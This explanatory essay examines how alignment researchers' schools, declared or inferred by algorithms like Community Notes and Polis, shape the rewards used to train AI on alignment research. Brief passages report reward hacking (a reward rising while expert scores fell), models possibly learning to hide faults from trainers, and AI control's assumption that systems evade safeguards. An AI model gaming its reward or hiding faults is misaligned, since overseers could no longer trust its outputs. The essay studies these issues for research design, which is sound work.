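# Declared schools or inferred rater groups: legitimacy and gaming in rewards for AI alignment research

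## Why does a rater's school affect the reward?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who supervise them. AI developers now use AI systems to do part of this research, and to train a system for it, they need a way to tell good research from bad. For much of the research, the only available measure is expert opinion. Alignment researchers read and score what the system writes, and a training procedure turns their scores into a reward, which is the number the system learns to increase.

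Experts disagree about what alignment research is worth doing and how to judge it, and some of them fall into schools that share views on these questions. Anyone who builds a reward from a mixed panel's scores decides, knowingly or not, how much weight each school gets. To decide this knowingly, they need to find out which school each rater belongs to. They can ask raters to declare their affiliation, or have an algorithm infer groups from patterns in the raters' past scores. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, and Polis, a tool for online consultations, already place people by how they rate or vote. The two methods can sort the same panel differently, and on a small panel the difference can be enough to change which research the AI learns to produce.

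### How a score becomes a reward

Some tasks can be graded without an expert. For example, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests and assign the reward. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks crisp in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Alignment research has a disproportionate number of fuzzy tasks. A team that wants a more capable model can measure its progress by running a benchmark after each round of training. An alignment team wants to know whether a model would take harmful actions once deployed, but it cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. It instead studies substitutes, such as honesty tests, models that researchers have deliberately made misbehave, and signals from a model's internals. It then has to judge how far the results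 apply to actual deployment.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between work that aims to raise a single number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, where evaluators can do little except think the question through. Much alignment research is experimental science, which Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about evaluating. Humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus on conceptual questions.

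Expert scores usually enter training through a reward model. Raters score a sample of the AI's outputs, and a developer trains a second model to predict what scores the raters would give to outputs they have not seen. During reinforcement learning, the AI writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers use a reward model because training can require more scored samples than any panel of researchers will read. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used up to around 100,000 scored samples when they trained directly on an expert's scores.

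Ye and Benton's experiment comes close to the case that matters here. They collected about 360 project proposals from two fellowships for AI safety researchers and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. Another copy of Haiku served as the reward model. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed report on each plan and then scoring it. Training directly on the Opus scores raised them by 18 points, which they treated as the largest gain possible on the task. Training on scores from a Haiku that had not been fine-tuned achieved 39% of that gain, after which the reward kept rising while the expert's scores fell. When they fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's full written assessments, adding fresh ones as training went on, the plan-writing model achieved the whole gain with a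 tenth of the expert samples.

This helps anyone with few experts, but it also makes the choice of experts more important, since each judgement now influences many more outputs. Because there was only one expert, the question of whose expertise to use never came up. Ye and Benton concede that their stand-in simplifies real expert preferences. Its feedback varied considerably, but variation within one grader is different from a standing disagreement between two camps. A human panel could replace the stand-in in the same procedure, but somebody would first have to write an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many raters' scores into one reward.

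Bowkis and colleagues argue that on the hardest fuzzy tasks, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, and that training on approval leaves behind mostly the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a reward made from ratings measures what the raters approve of. With a panel drawn from one school, the errors that school tends to miss would remain, and nobody on the panel would be well placed to notice them.

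### What one panel agreed on

One recent panel gives an idea of how much real experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do. They recruited ten empirical safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, from the MATS research fellowship and from Constellation, an independent research centre. An AI system wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four of the ten raters, who also stated how confident they were. The raters then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

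Before the discussions, a rater's preference between two proposals matched that of raters in the other pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, agreement across all levels of confidence was slightly lower, at 49%, but it was 68% for the 65 of 353 comparisons in which raters were strongly confident. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only where raters were already sure of their judgements.

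For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident rater had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and they capped the number of times any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time. They say they were looking for cases where humans agree, which makes sense for a benchmark because a test needs an answer key. But this selection also leaves fewer disputed cases, which are the ones where a rater's school would matter. A developer who trains an AI on expert ratings has to assign a reward to disputed outputs too, or drop them from training and accept that the AI learns nothing from them.

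None of the filters checks whether other raters agreed, so a confident rater's minority view can still become the official answer. Two raters supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. If both belonged to the same school, that school's taste would strongly influence the answer key. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because the paper identifies its raters only by number.

Baig and colleagues recorded the raters' discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one rater had misread the proposal. In 23%, the raters had different empirical expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. A school is roughly a group with shared expectations and priorities, so differences between schools could explain up to 44% of the disagreements.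 This is a loose upper bound, because colleagues within a school also differ in these ways and the classification does not record who sided with whom.

In other respects, the panel probably understates how divided the field is. All ten raters did empirical work, and the instructions gave them a common standard by telling them to grade as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Baig and colleagues warn that these raters' views may not represent those of other safety researchers.

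A smaller finding from Baig and colleagues is that AI models shown examples of the raters' past scores often based their predictions on a rater's habits. One model described rater R1 as a cautious scorer who marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data and reserved rare high marks for concrete security measurements and work on training. Baig and colleagues regard predicting from a rater's habits as a crude shortcut, and it did not reliably make the models more accurate, but a reward model that used it would still favor research that suits that rater's taste.

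### Some rival schools

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, offers the clearest current example. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Researchers in the pragmatic school they describe choose problems that stand directly in the way of advanced AI going well, favour those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress by experiment.

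Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* by defending the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao makes two main arguments. First, when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, such as when it may be hiding its aims, researchers can tell them apart by understanding the mechanism. Second, future systems will probably look very different from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. The ambitious school has its own tests, such as whether a proposed circuit inside the network is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, and sees this as room for progress.

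A critic in the comments below Gao's post replied that no human could hold all the detail of a modern AI system in their head, and that once the ambitious goal is reduced to better answers to particular questions, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The two camps are not hostile, though. The same critic likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue, and Gao thanks Nanda for comments on a draft. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, argues that each side is partly right and proposes a third approach, training AI assistants to do the interpreting. A researcher persuaded by that response would have trouble choosing if asked to declare one of only two schools.

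Researchers also change schools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed mainly for full understanding, shifted substantially over the previous year towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. The school that a team member declared in 2025 might well be out of date.

Outside interpretability, researchers often divide over what to assume. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* maps the field's research agendas and the standing critiques of each. Its compilers call themselves non-specialists and spent only about two hours on each entry, so it is useful mainly as a guide to who disputes what. The largest agenda it lists is iterative alignment, the practice at most AI companies of correcting a model's behaviour through further training. According to the review, this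 agenda assumes, among other things, that progress will be smooth and that a model would find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. AI control researchers work from the opposite assumption, that early powerful systems are misaligned and trying to get round their safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. A researcher in iterative alignment could see a plan to train away a known fault as central, while a control researcher may ask how anyone would know that the model had not merely learned to hide it.

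It is less certain whether such differences show up as groups in actual ratings. The *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate research directions in AI reliability and security, found the widest spread of opinion on putting safety mechanisms into practice. It also found a wide spread on several foundational topics, especially over how tractable they are. A wide spread could come from two schools that disagree or from many individuals with differing views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and reports two world views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The respondents did not declare either view. Field inferred the two views from correlations between answers, much as an algorithm might. These correlations do not establish that the experts form two distinct groups,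 because a population spread evenly between the two views would produce correlations too. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, so the survey also provides little evidence about divisions within alignment research.

### Twelve raters and two proposals

To illustrate the effect of grouping, suppose an AI has written two research proposals in answer to the same question, and twelve alignment researchers score each from 0 to 1. Proposal P would test, within a few months, whether a simple detector can use a model's internal activity to identify its deceptive answers. Proposal Q would spend the same time developing a complete explanation of how one very small model performs one task. Eight of the raters are pragmatists, who give P 0.95 and Q 0.50. The other four, from the ambitious school, give Q 0.75 but P only 0.20, because they expect the detector to fail on later models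 for reasons nobody will understand.

The simplest aggregation rule is the pooled mean, the average of all twelve scores. P wins under this rule, with 0.70 to Q's 0.583. The rule doesn't take schools into account, so whoever recruits the panel can decide the winner by choosing how many raters come from each school. If the panel had six pragmatists and six ambitious researchers, and opinions within each school stayed the same, Q would have won by 0.625 to 0.575.

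The equal-school rule is meant to take that power away from the recruiter. It averages the scores within each group, then gives every group the same weight regardless of size. With groups of eight and four, P scores 0.575, the average of 0.95 and 0.20, and Q scores 0.625, the average of 0.50 and 0.75. Q wins, as it would on the balanced panel. The drawback is that each rater in the group of four now counts twice as much as each rater in the group of eight, and the only member of a school would count as much as all the members of a rival school combined.

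If one of the eight now declares the ambitious school and no scores change, grouping by declaration gives groups of seven and five. The seven still average 0.95 for P and 0.50 for Q, but the five now average 0.35 for P and 0.70 for Q, because they include someone with a pragmatist's scores. P gets 0.65 and Q gets 0.60, so P wins. An algorithm that groups raters by their scores would still put the same eight people in one group and the other four in another, so Q would still win. The reward here depends on whether anyone asks raters for their school and, if so, on one person's answer.

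| How the scores are combined | P | Q | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean of all twelve | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |
| Equal-school rule, groups of eight and four | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q |
| Equal-school rule, groups of seven and five | 0.650 | 0.600 | P |

One rater's change of label is enough to put P ahead of Q under the equal-school rule. Let w be the share of the total weight that falls on raters who score as the pragmatists do. P beats Q when 0.95w + 0.20(1 − w) is larger than 0.50w + 0.75(1 − w), which means w must be greater than 0.55. Under the pooled mean, w is two thirds. Under the equal-school rule with the original groups, it is one half. After the change of label, the remaining seven pragmatists still hold half of the total weight, and the rater who moved holds a fifth of the other half, so w rises to 0.60. P then leads by only 0.05, but reinforcement learning compares answers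 to the same prompt with one another. If these two are the only answers, the one with the higher reward becomes more likely and the other less likely, however narrow the lead.

The numbers in this example are close to the tipping point. Had the four scored Q at 0.90, one changed label would have left Q ahead, by 0.66 to 0.65. The size of the panel matters more than the exact scores. On a panel of 800 and 400 with the same opinions, one changed label would move w from 50% to about 50.1%, and 45 people would have to change theirs before P won. So a result about one person's influence in a crowd as large as Community Notes' does not automatically apply to a dozen known experts, who each hold far more of the weight.

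Some designers prefer a bridging rule, which rewards an output only if groups of raters who usually disagree both approve of it. In one simple version, the reward is the lower of the two group averages. With groups of eight and four, P gets 0.20 and Q gets 0.50. With seven and five, P gets 0.35 and Q still gets 0.50. Q wins both times, and three pragmatists would have to be given the other label to reverse the result. The rule is less sensitive to how raters are labelled in this example, but someone still has to decide who belongs to each group. It also favours Q, which the pragmatists were lukewarm about, over P, which two thirds of the panel thought excellent.

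The rater who changed the outcome may have declared the ambitious school only to help P, which is a serious risk for any rule that relies on labels. But the rater could also be a researcher who trained in that school, still believes in its aims and thinks P is an excellent proposal. Two scores are weak evidence against what that person says about their own views. Grouping by declaration accepts the researcher's account, but it counts a pragmatist's scores as the ambitious school's. Grouping by ratings avoids this, but it assigns the researcher to a school they would say is not theirs.

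## How does an algorithm infer rater groups, and who makes its choices?

An algorithm that infers rater groups uses a table of past ratings, with a row for each rater and a column for each item, to assign each rater a viewpoint. Community Notes and Polis both do this without asking people what they believe. Community Notes places each rater on a line, while Polis sorts people into separate groups. The designers of both systems made several choices before the algorithm ran, and different choices could have produced different groups.

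### Community Notes: a position on a line

Contributors to Community Notes rate one another's corrections, called notes, as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The algorithm converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. In *Birdwatch*, a paper that uses the system's original name, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain that they had no prior information about raters' beliefs and estimated viewpoints from the ratings alone. Their model predicts the rating r that rater u will give note n:

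r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, over and above what the other terms explain.
- f_u is the rater position, and f_n is the note's position on the same line. Their product raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

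A computer fits the model by starting with arbitrary values for all these numbers, comparing the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusting the values step by step to reduce the total squared error. Raters who like and dislike the same notes end up near each other, because similar positions are the simplest way to reproduce their ratings. The line has no labels, so someone has to work out from the results what the two ends stand for.

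The fit also penalises large values. Wojcik and colleagues multiplied the squares of μ, i_u and i_n by 0.15, but the squares of the positions by only 0.03. Because the penalty on positions is five times smaller, the fit uses positions to explain as much of the ratings as it can and attributes the rest to i_n, the note's own score. X shows a note to the public only if its i_n reaches a threshold, which was 0.40 in 2022. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, gives the same figure.

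Selvam and colleagues describe finding a note's numbers, once the raters' own numbers are fixed, as drawing a straight line through the note's ratings, with rater position on the horizontal axis. The slope is f_n, and the height at position zero is i_n. The line is steep with a modest i_n if one side likes the note and the other dislikes it, and flat and high if both sides like it. Adding many supporters from one side raises i_n only a little, because the slope can account for their approval.

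In the twelve-rater example, the winner depends on where zero falls. This simplified version leaves out the penalties and differences in leniency, and assumes that earlier ratings placed the eight pragmatists at +1/2 and the four ambitious researchers at −1/2. The line for P, the deception detector, rises from 0.20 to 0.95 and passes through 0.575 at zero. The line for Q, the full explanation of a small model, falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and passes through 0.625 at zero. These values at zero are the scores that the equal-school rule gave, and Q wins. If everyone's position shifts down by a sixth, the pragmatists are at +1/3 and the ambitious researchers at −2/3. The new lines fit every score just as well, but their values at zero are now the pooled means, 0.70 for P and 0.583 for Q, so P wins. The scores alone therefore can't determine which placement is right. In the full model, penalties chosen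 by the designers determine the placement.

### Who counts, and on how many dimensions

Before fitting the model, Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. After a first fit, they also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar test for people who had written notes removed about half of the raters. They wanted to keep very low-quality users from influencing the scores, which makes sense on a social network open to almost anyone. On a panel of experts, the same filter could remove a minority school for disagreeing too often.

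The minimums would also cause trouble on a small panel. Baig and colleagues collected only four ratings per proposal, so a five-rating minimum would have discarded every proposal. In the twelve-rater example, the model would have to estimate 29 numbers (two for each rater, two for each proposal, and μ) from 24 scores. Only the penalties, or a long record of earlier scores, would give the raters definite positions.

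The designers also chose the number of dimensions. X places each rater on a single line, though it could have used two or more dimensions. In 2022 Wojcik and colleagues said the single line was meant to avoid overfitting a small dataset, or learning accidents of the data. Adding a second dimension reduced the prediction error on ratings held back from the fit only from 0.076 to 0.073, and made the results harder to interpret and replicate. The researchers expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew.

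By January 2025 the dataset had grown to about 127 million ratings, but X still used one dimension. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, now give a different reason. With more dimensions, the algorithm might treat differences in writing style, tone or taste in humour as divisions that a note has to bridge. A single dimension captures the main disagreement, which is typically political.

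That is a sensible choice for a fact-checking system, but it also decides which disagreements deserve protection. Someone would have to make the same decision for alignment research. Raters may disagree about whether to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, and separately about whether to assume that early powerful systems are already deceptive. A single line can represent one of these disagreements or a blend of the two, so it cannot separately record the views of a researcher who sides with the pragmatists on the first question and with AI control researchers on the second.

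Wojcik and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their method did not need to divide people into distinct groups, but X has since divided raters at zero. According to Selvam and colleagues, a note now needs at least four Helpful ratings from raters on each side, as well as a high enough i_n. If a developer copied this rule for the twelve-rater panel and the four ambitious researchers were the only raters on their side of zero, each of them would have a veto.

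Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a document for the company's Oversight Board, explains that Meta first built its system on X's published algorithm. But Meta's system calculates separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" and combines them into one score. Meta's *Community Notes*, a public guide, adds that the system uses only rating history to infer who normally disagrees, and that a contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count.

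### Polis: from votes to groups

The Polis software serves a different purpose, which is to show participants in a consultation where they agree and disagree. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Polis* and illustrate it with a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether Uber should be legal.

Polis first builds a vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. If someone never saw a statement, Polis fills in the average vote of those who did. It removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a minimum that Small and colleagues based on experience but call "somewhat arbitrary". Close to 2,000 people took part in the Uber consultation and submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote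 minimum, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained.

Polis then applies dimension reduction, because 98 votes per person are too many to plot. It uses principal components analysis to make a map with two axes. The first axis is the direction along which participants' votes differ most, and the second is the direction that captures most of the remaining variation. In the Uber consultation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation and roughly separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The map therefore left out almost 72% of the variation in votes.

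Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who vote on few statements towards the centre of the map. It corrects for this by moving them outwards. Someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they otherwise would. Small and colleagues report that when moderators removed a statement, a bug made the software count it as a vote, which weakened the correction for everyone in a way participants would have had little chance of noticing.

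Polis then sorts the points on the map into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. K has to be set in advance, so Polis tries every K from two to five and picks the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when people are close to their own group and far from the others. Polis switches to a new K only after that K has scored best four times in a row, so that the display does not keep changing as votes come in.

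Polis always sorts participants into between two and five groups. It would therefore divide a panel of researchers even if they had no real schools, and it could not identify more than five schools.

The number of groups can decide the reward. Suppose the twelve raters' past votes split the eight pragmatists into groups of five and three, although all eight still give P and Q the same scores as before. Under the equal-school rule, Q wins with two groups. With three, the pragmatists hold two of the three equal shares, so P wins by 0.70 to 0.583. The outcome therefore depends on whether two or three clusters fit the past votes slightly better.

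The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect such groups. It describes k-means as very old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but keeps it because the results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret. A companion entry, *Opinion Group*, adds that an organiser could define groups without an algorithm, by how people respond to a few hand-picked statements. For alignment researchers, that would be a compromise between declaring a school and having one inferred, because raters would not have to name a school but could see which questions determined their group.

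The groups also depend on the statements, since people can only divide over what they vote on. Organisers can write the opening statements and remove later ones. The software chooses which statement to show each participant next. It favours statements that are new, that many people agree with, that few people pass on, or that help place people on the map. Small and colleagues warn that even light moderation can introduce bias, and that the system relies on well-meaning moderators.

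They also say that the method needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. A panel of twelve is below that minimum, though they mention a small group of Dungeons & Dragons players who used Polis successfully to plan their games.

The main choices in the two systems compare as follows.

| Choice | Community Notes | Polis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the items | Human contributors and, since 2025, AI writers | Participants, plus opening statements from organisers |
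| Who rates which items | Contributors choose, and X also asks some for ratings | Software selects each participant's next statement, partly at random |
| Minimum record | Ten ratings per rater and five per note in the 2022 version | Seven votes per participant |
| Dimensions | One | Two |
| Number of groups | None in the model, but one rule uses the two sides of zero | Two to five, by silhouette score |
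| Sign of broad support | i_n of at least 0.40 | A high product of the groups' agreement rates |

Polis's measure of broad support contains another choice that matters more on a small panel. The measure estimates each group's agreement rate as if one extra person had agreed and another had not. This hardly changes the rate for a group of 600, but the rate for a group of one can't exceed two thirds, even if that member agrees.

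The platform's employees made most of the choices for Community Notes. For Polis, the developers fixed the numerical settings, and whoever runs a consultation decides whom to invite, which statements to open with and how to moderate. The people being grouped did not choose the method in either system. A developer who lets an algorithm find the schools on a research panel has still made all of these choices or accepted someone else's.

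### Does the inferred line mean anything?

The best evidence that an inferred position can be more than an artefact of these choices comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*. They refitted the Community Notes model to 133 million ratings and compared the resulting line with politics in 13 countries. To measure politics independently of the ratings, they extracted the main division in each country from data on which members of parliament X users followed.

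They then tested whether this division predicted which side of zero a note fell on, based on who had written the post it was attached to. For a random pair of notes, one from each side, the political positions of the posts' writers put the two in the right order about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, the dividing line closely matched left and right. In Japan and Brazil, it also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions. The algorithm had no information about politics, and X had developed and tested it in the United States.

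This is good evidence that the method can find a real division from ratings alone. It is weaker evidence about individual raters, because the main test concerns the positions of notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that, in the United States, contributors' positions correlate at 0.74 with the political leaning of the news outlets they cite, but they could not check how often the algorithm puts a contributor on the wrong side, because X publishes nothing about contributors' politics. On a panel of twelve, one mistake of this kind can change the reward. A developer with a panel of known researchers could at least ask them where they stand and compare their answers with their inferred positions.

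Wojcik and colleagues had earlier compared the system's results with declared party affiliation, though in a survey of people who were not contributors. Self-identified Democrats found the notes that the model selected about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. The inferred line therefore helped find notes that respondents from both parties valued.

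National politics may be an unusually easy case, however. Over three quarters of the ratings in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data concern political content, and parties have spent decades organising opinion around familiar divisions. Alignment researchers may have no single division as strong. If so, the algorithm will still divide them, perhaps by something as unimportant as whether they like short proposals.

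Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the system leaves most disputes unresolved. Only 12% of the proposed notes arguing that a post was misleading reached Helpful status, and 85% never got a verdict. Among American notes, 39% of those about scams succeeded, compared with 6% of those about presidential candidates and parties. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the share of polarising content left unresolved a design choice. The platform makes that choice openly through its threshold and less visibly through the penalties. A developer who used i_n as a reward for alignment research would face the same choice. Proposals that divide the schools would tend to earn little, even when one school is right about them.

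### From inferred positions to AI training

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI systems write notes while only humans rate them. It also outlines a way to train an AI using such a score, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft note, and the system would combine these predictions into an expected i_n, which would serve as the reward.

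This resembles the usual procedure for training on human ratings, with a bridging rule combining the ratings. Li and colleagues warn that under a simple version the AI would quickly learn to write safe, bland notes, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. Blandness would be a serious fault in a research proposal, though it may be tolerable in a two-sentence correction.

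X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. A year later, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) described the largest of them, the Community Writer, which SpaceXAI runs. It drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and with CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training in researching and writing notes.

Miller and colleagues say that this extra training used "Community Notes data", including information about what people had previously found helpful. They don't specify whether that means individual ratings, i_n scores, final verdicts or the text of successful notes, and they don't name the training method. So their description doesn't show that SpaceXAI carried out the 2025 proposal, or that CN Grok was trained directly on rater positions. If it was trained on final verdicts, rater positions influenced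 it indirectly, because the algorithm estimates them before it reaches a verdict.

Inferred positions more clearly affect two other parts of the Community Writer. Another customised version of Grok, the Helpfulness Rejector, screens drafts before submission. SpaceXAI trained it on Community Notes data to predict whether a note would reach Helpful status, which depends on how the algorithm places raters. A simpler statistical model then monitors the ratings of submitted notes. It receives separate counts of ratings from raters with negative, neutral and positive positions, and withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

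These systems already operate on a large scale. Miller and colleagues calculate that the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status during four weeks in June 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

Raters' positions now depend partly on how they rate text from models trained on earlier ratings. If those models learn to avoid whatever divides raters, later ratings will contain fewer of the disagreements that the algorithm uses to estimate those positions. Community Notes is partly protected because humans still write many of its notes. Among posts with a Helpful note in the June data, 30% had only human-written notes. A research panel that scores only one AI's proposals would lack that protection, unless the developer mixed in proposals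 written by researchers from each school.

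## What makes declared schools accountable?

Researchers don't choose to join an inferred group. An algorithm may group four of them because they scored past proposals alike, and they may never learn that the group exists. If an AI trained on their scores learns to write bad research, outsiders have nobody to question about it. Members of a declared school know they belong to it, but whether they are accountable depends on who can question them and what happens if their answers are poor.

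On a rating panel, accountability can run in three directions:

- The rater answers to the school. If someone scores proposals as a member of the ambitious school, other members can ask for reasons and object if the scores misrepresent them.
- The school answers to outsiders, who can ask what it counts as good research and compare its members' scores with the reply.
- The operator, meaning whoever recruits the panel and writes the aggregation rule, answers to the schools and to outsiders for how the labels affect the reward.

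Declaring schools makes the first two possible but helps less with the third, because an operator who asks for labels still writes the list of schools and decides how much each one counts.

### What a declaration provides

Declaring a school is a form of consent if the rater knows how the operator will use the label and can refuse to give one. In a small field, refusing may be hard. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published their priorities, so a member who declared a rival school would be contradicting colleagues in public. An employer or funder that wanted a particular reward could also press its staff or grantees to declare whichever school was short of members. These worries are based on incentives, and nobody seems to have documented such pressure on a rating panel.

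The operator also has to decide how to treat raters who decline to declare a school. Suppose two of the eight pragmatists in the twelve-rater example leave the question blank and all scores stay the same. Under the equal-school rule, the result depends on how the operator treats those two.

| Treatment of the two undeclared raters | P | Q | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q |
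| Count them as a third school | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |
| Let each keep a twelfth of the weight, and split the rest equally between the two schools | 0.638 | 0.604 | P |

Two people who only wanted to keep their views private could lose all their influence or change which proposal wins.

Letting raters leave a school and start another raises a similar problem. Raters need that freedom because labels are coarse and some researchers hold mixed views or fit neither camp. But if a single pragmatist leaves to start a school, the equal-school rule gives that person a third of the total weight, which is enough for P to win. The operator could prevent this by setting a minimum school size, but that would shut out views held by only one or two raters.

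Others can also check a public label against what a person has written. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2017) predicted economists' political ideology from phrases in their academic articles, and validated the predictions against the economists' observed political behaviour. They also found that predicted ideology correlates with the size of the effects economists report on policy questions. Alignment researchers publish papers and argue on public forums, so comparing their writing with their declared school might expose someone who declares the ambitious school but has never shown interest in its aims. The comparison could also wrongly flag someone who had recently changed their mind, since published work lags behind opinion. The same method would let an operator assign a school to people who had declined to name one, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

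Finally, a declared school can choose people to speak for it. AI alignment could borrow from psychotherapy, which has had rival schools for much longer. There, researchers' allegiance to one approach affects the results of trials comparing approaches. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis, describes trials in which proponents of each approach plan and supervise their own side's treatment. It also cautions against treating allegiance as deliberate cheating, since people tend to believe in their own ideas. On a research panel, each school could write down how it judges proposals and name someone to explain its scores.

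Requiring schools to publish and defend their views favours those that are already organised. A team at a large company can publish a statement and send someone to defend it. A few researchers at different universities who share an unfashionable idea may not know how many others hold it. If the form for declaring a school lists only those with spokespeople, these researchers must pick the nearest one or tick "other".

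### Do declared traits predict ratings?

The equal-school rule can protect a viewpoint only to the extent that raters' declared schools reveal how they score. If the labels had no connection with scores, the rule would protect no viewpoint. Each school's average would mix every opinion on the panel, and the rule would only give extra weight to raters who happened to be in smaller schools.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who rate offensive comments, emails or chatbot conversations, and the traits they declare are mostly demographic. Demographic groups are not schools of thought, because two people of the same age and education have not committed to a shared position and neither can speak for the other. These studies still help show which kinds of self-description are informative.

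Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people, covering five tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings it had seen in training. For new people, the improvement was negligible. The gains came mainly from raters with a combination of traits that nobody else shared, so the model was using the traits to identify individual raters. On a panel of twelve, two or three declared facts would identify almost everyone. A reward model given each rater's school, employer and career stage could therefore learn twelve people's habits and appear to have learned what the schools believe.

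*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a rater to a model that predicts the rater's ratings. Past ratings generally gave the best predictions, followed by a short written description of the rater's values, which another model had inferred from those ratings. Demographic traits usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where declared political affiliation was highly predictive. Affiliation is the closest of these traits to a declared school, because people choose an affiliation partly for its views on the questions the survey asked. Even so, clusters of raters based on their inferred values predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

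Knowing raters' politics does not always help explain their ratings. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which observable attributes, including political leaning, explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. How much a declaration helps seems to depend on how closely it relates to what people are rating. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful or offensive language with up to 19 characteristics per rater. In two of them, no characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In the third, only how much a rater valued protecting vulnerable people had an effect that held up in both halves of the sample. In the fourth, only attitudes to the particular comment, such as whether the rater thought it should be removed, had effects that held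 up in all three subsets tested.

That last question nearly repeats the request for a rating, so it is of little use as a label. But an operator could ask alignment researchers questions that are broader than a single item and narrower than a general affiliation, such as whether they expect early powerful systems to deceive their trainers, or whether a fix that works for unknown reasons is worth having. The answers would probably predict scores better than the name of a school, though they would not give the school a spokesperson.

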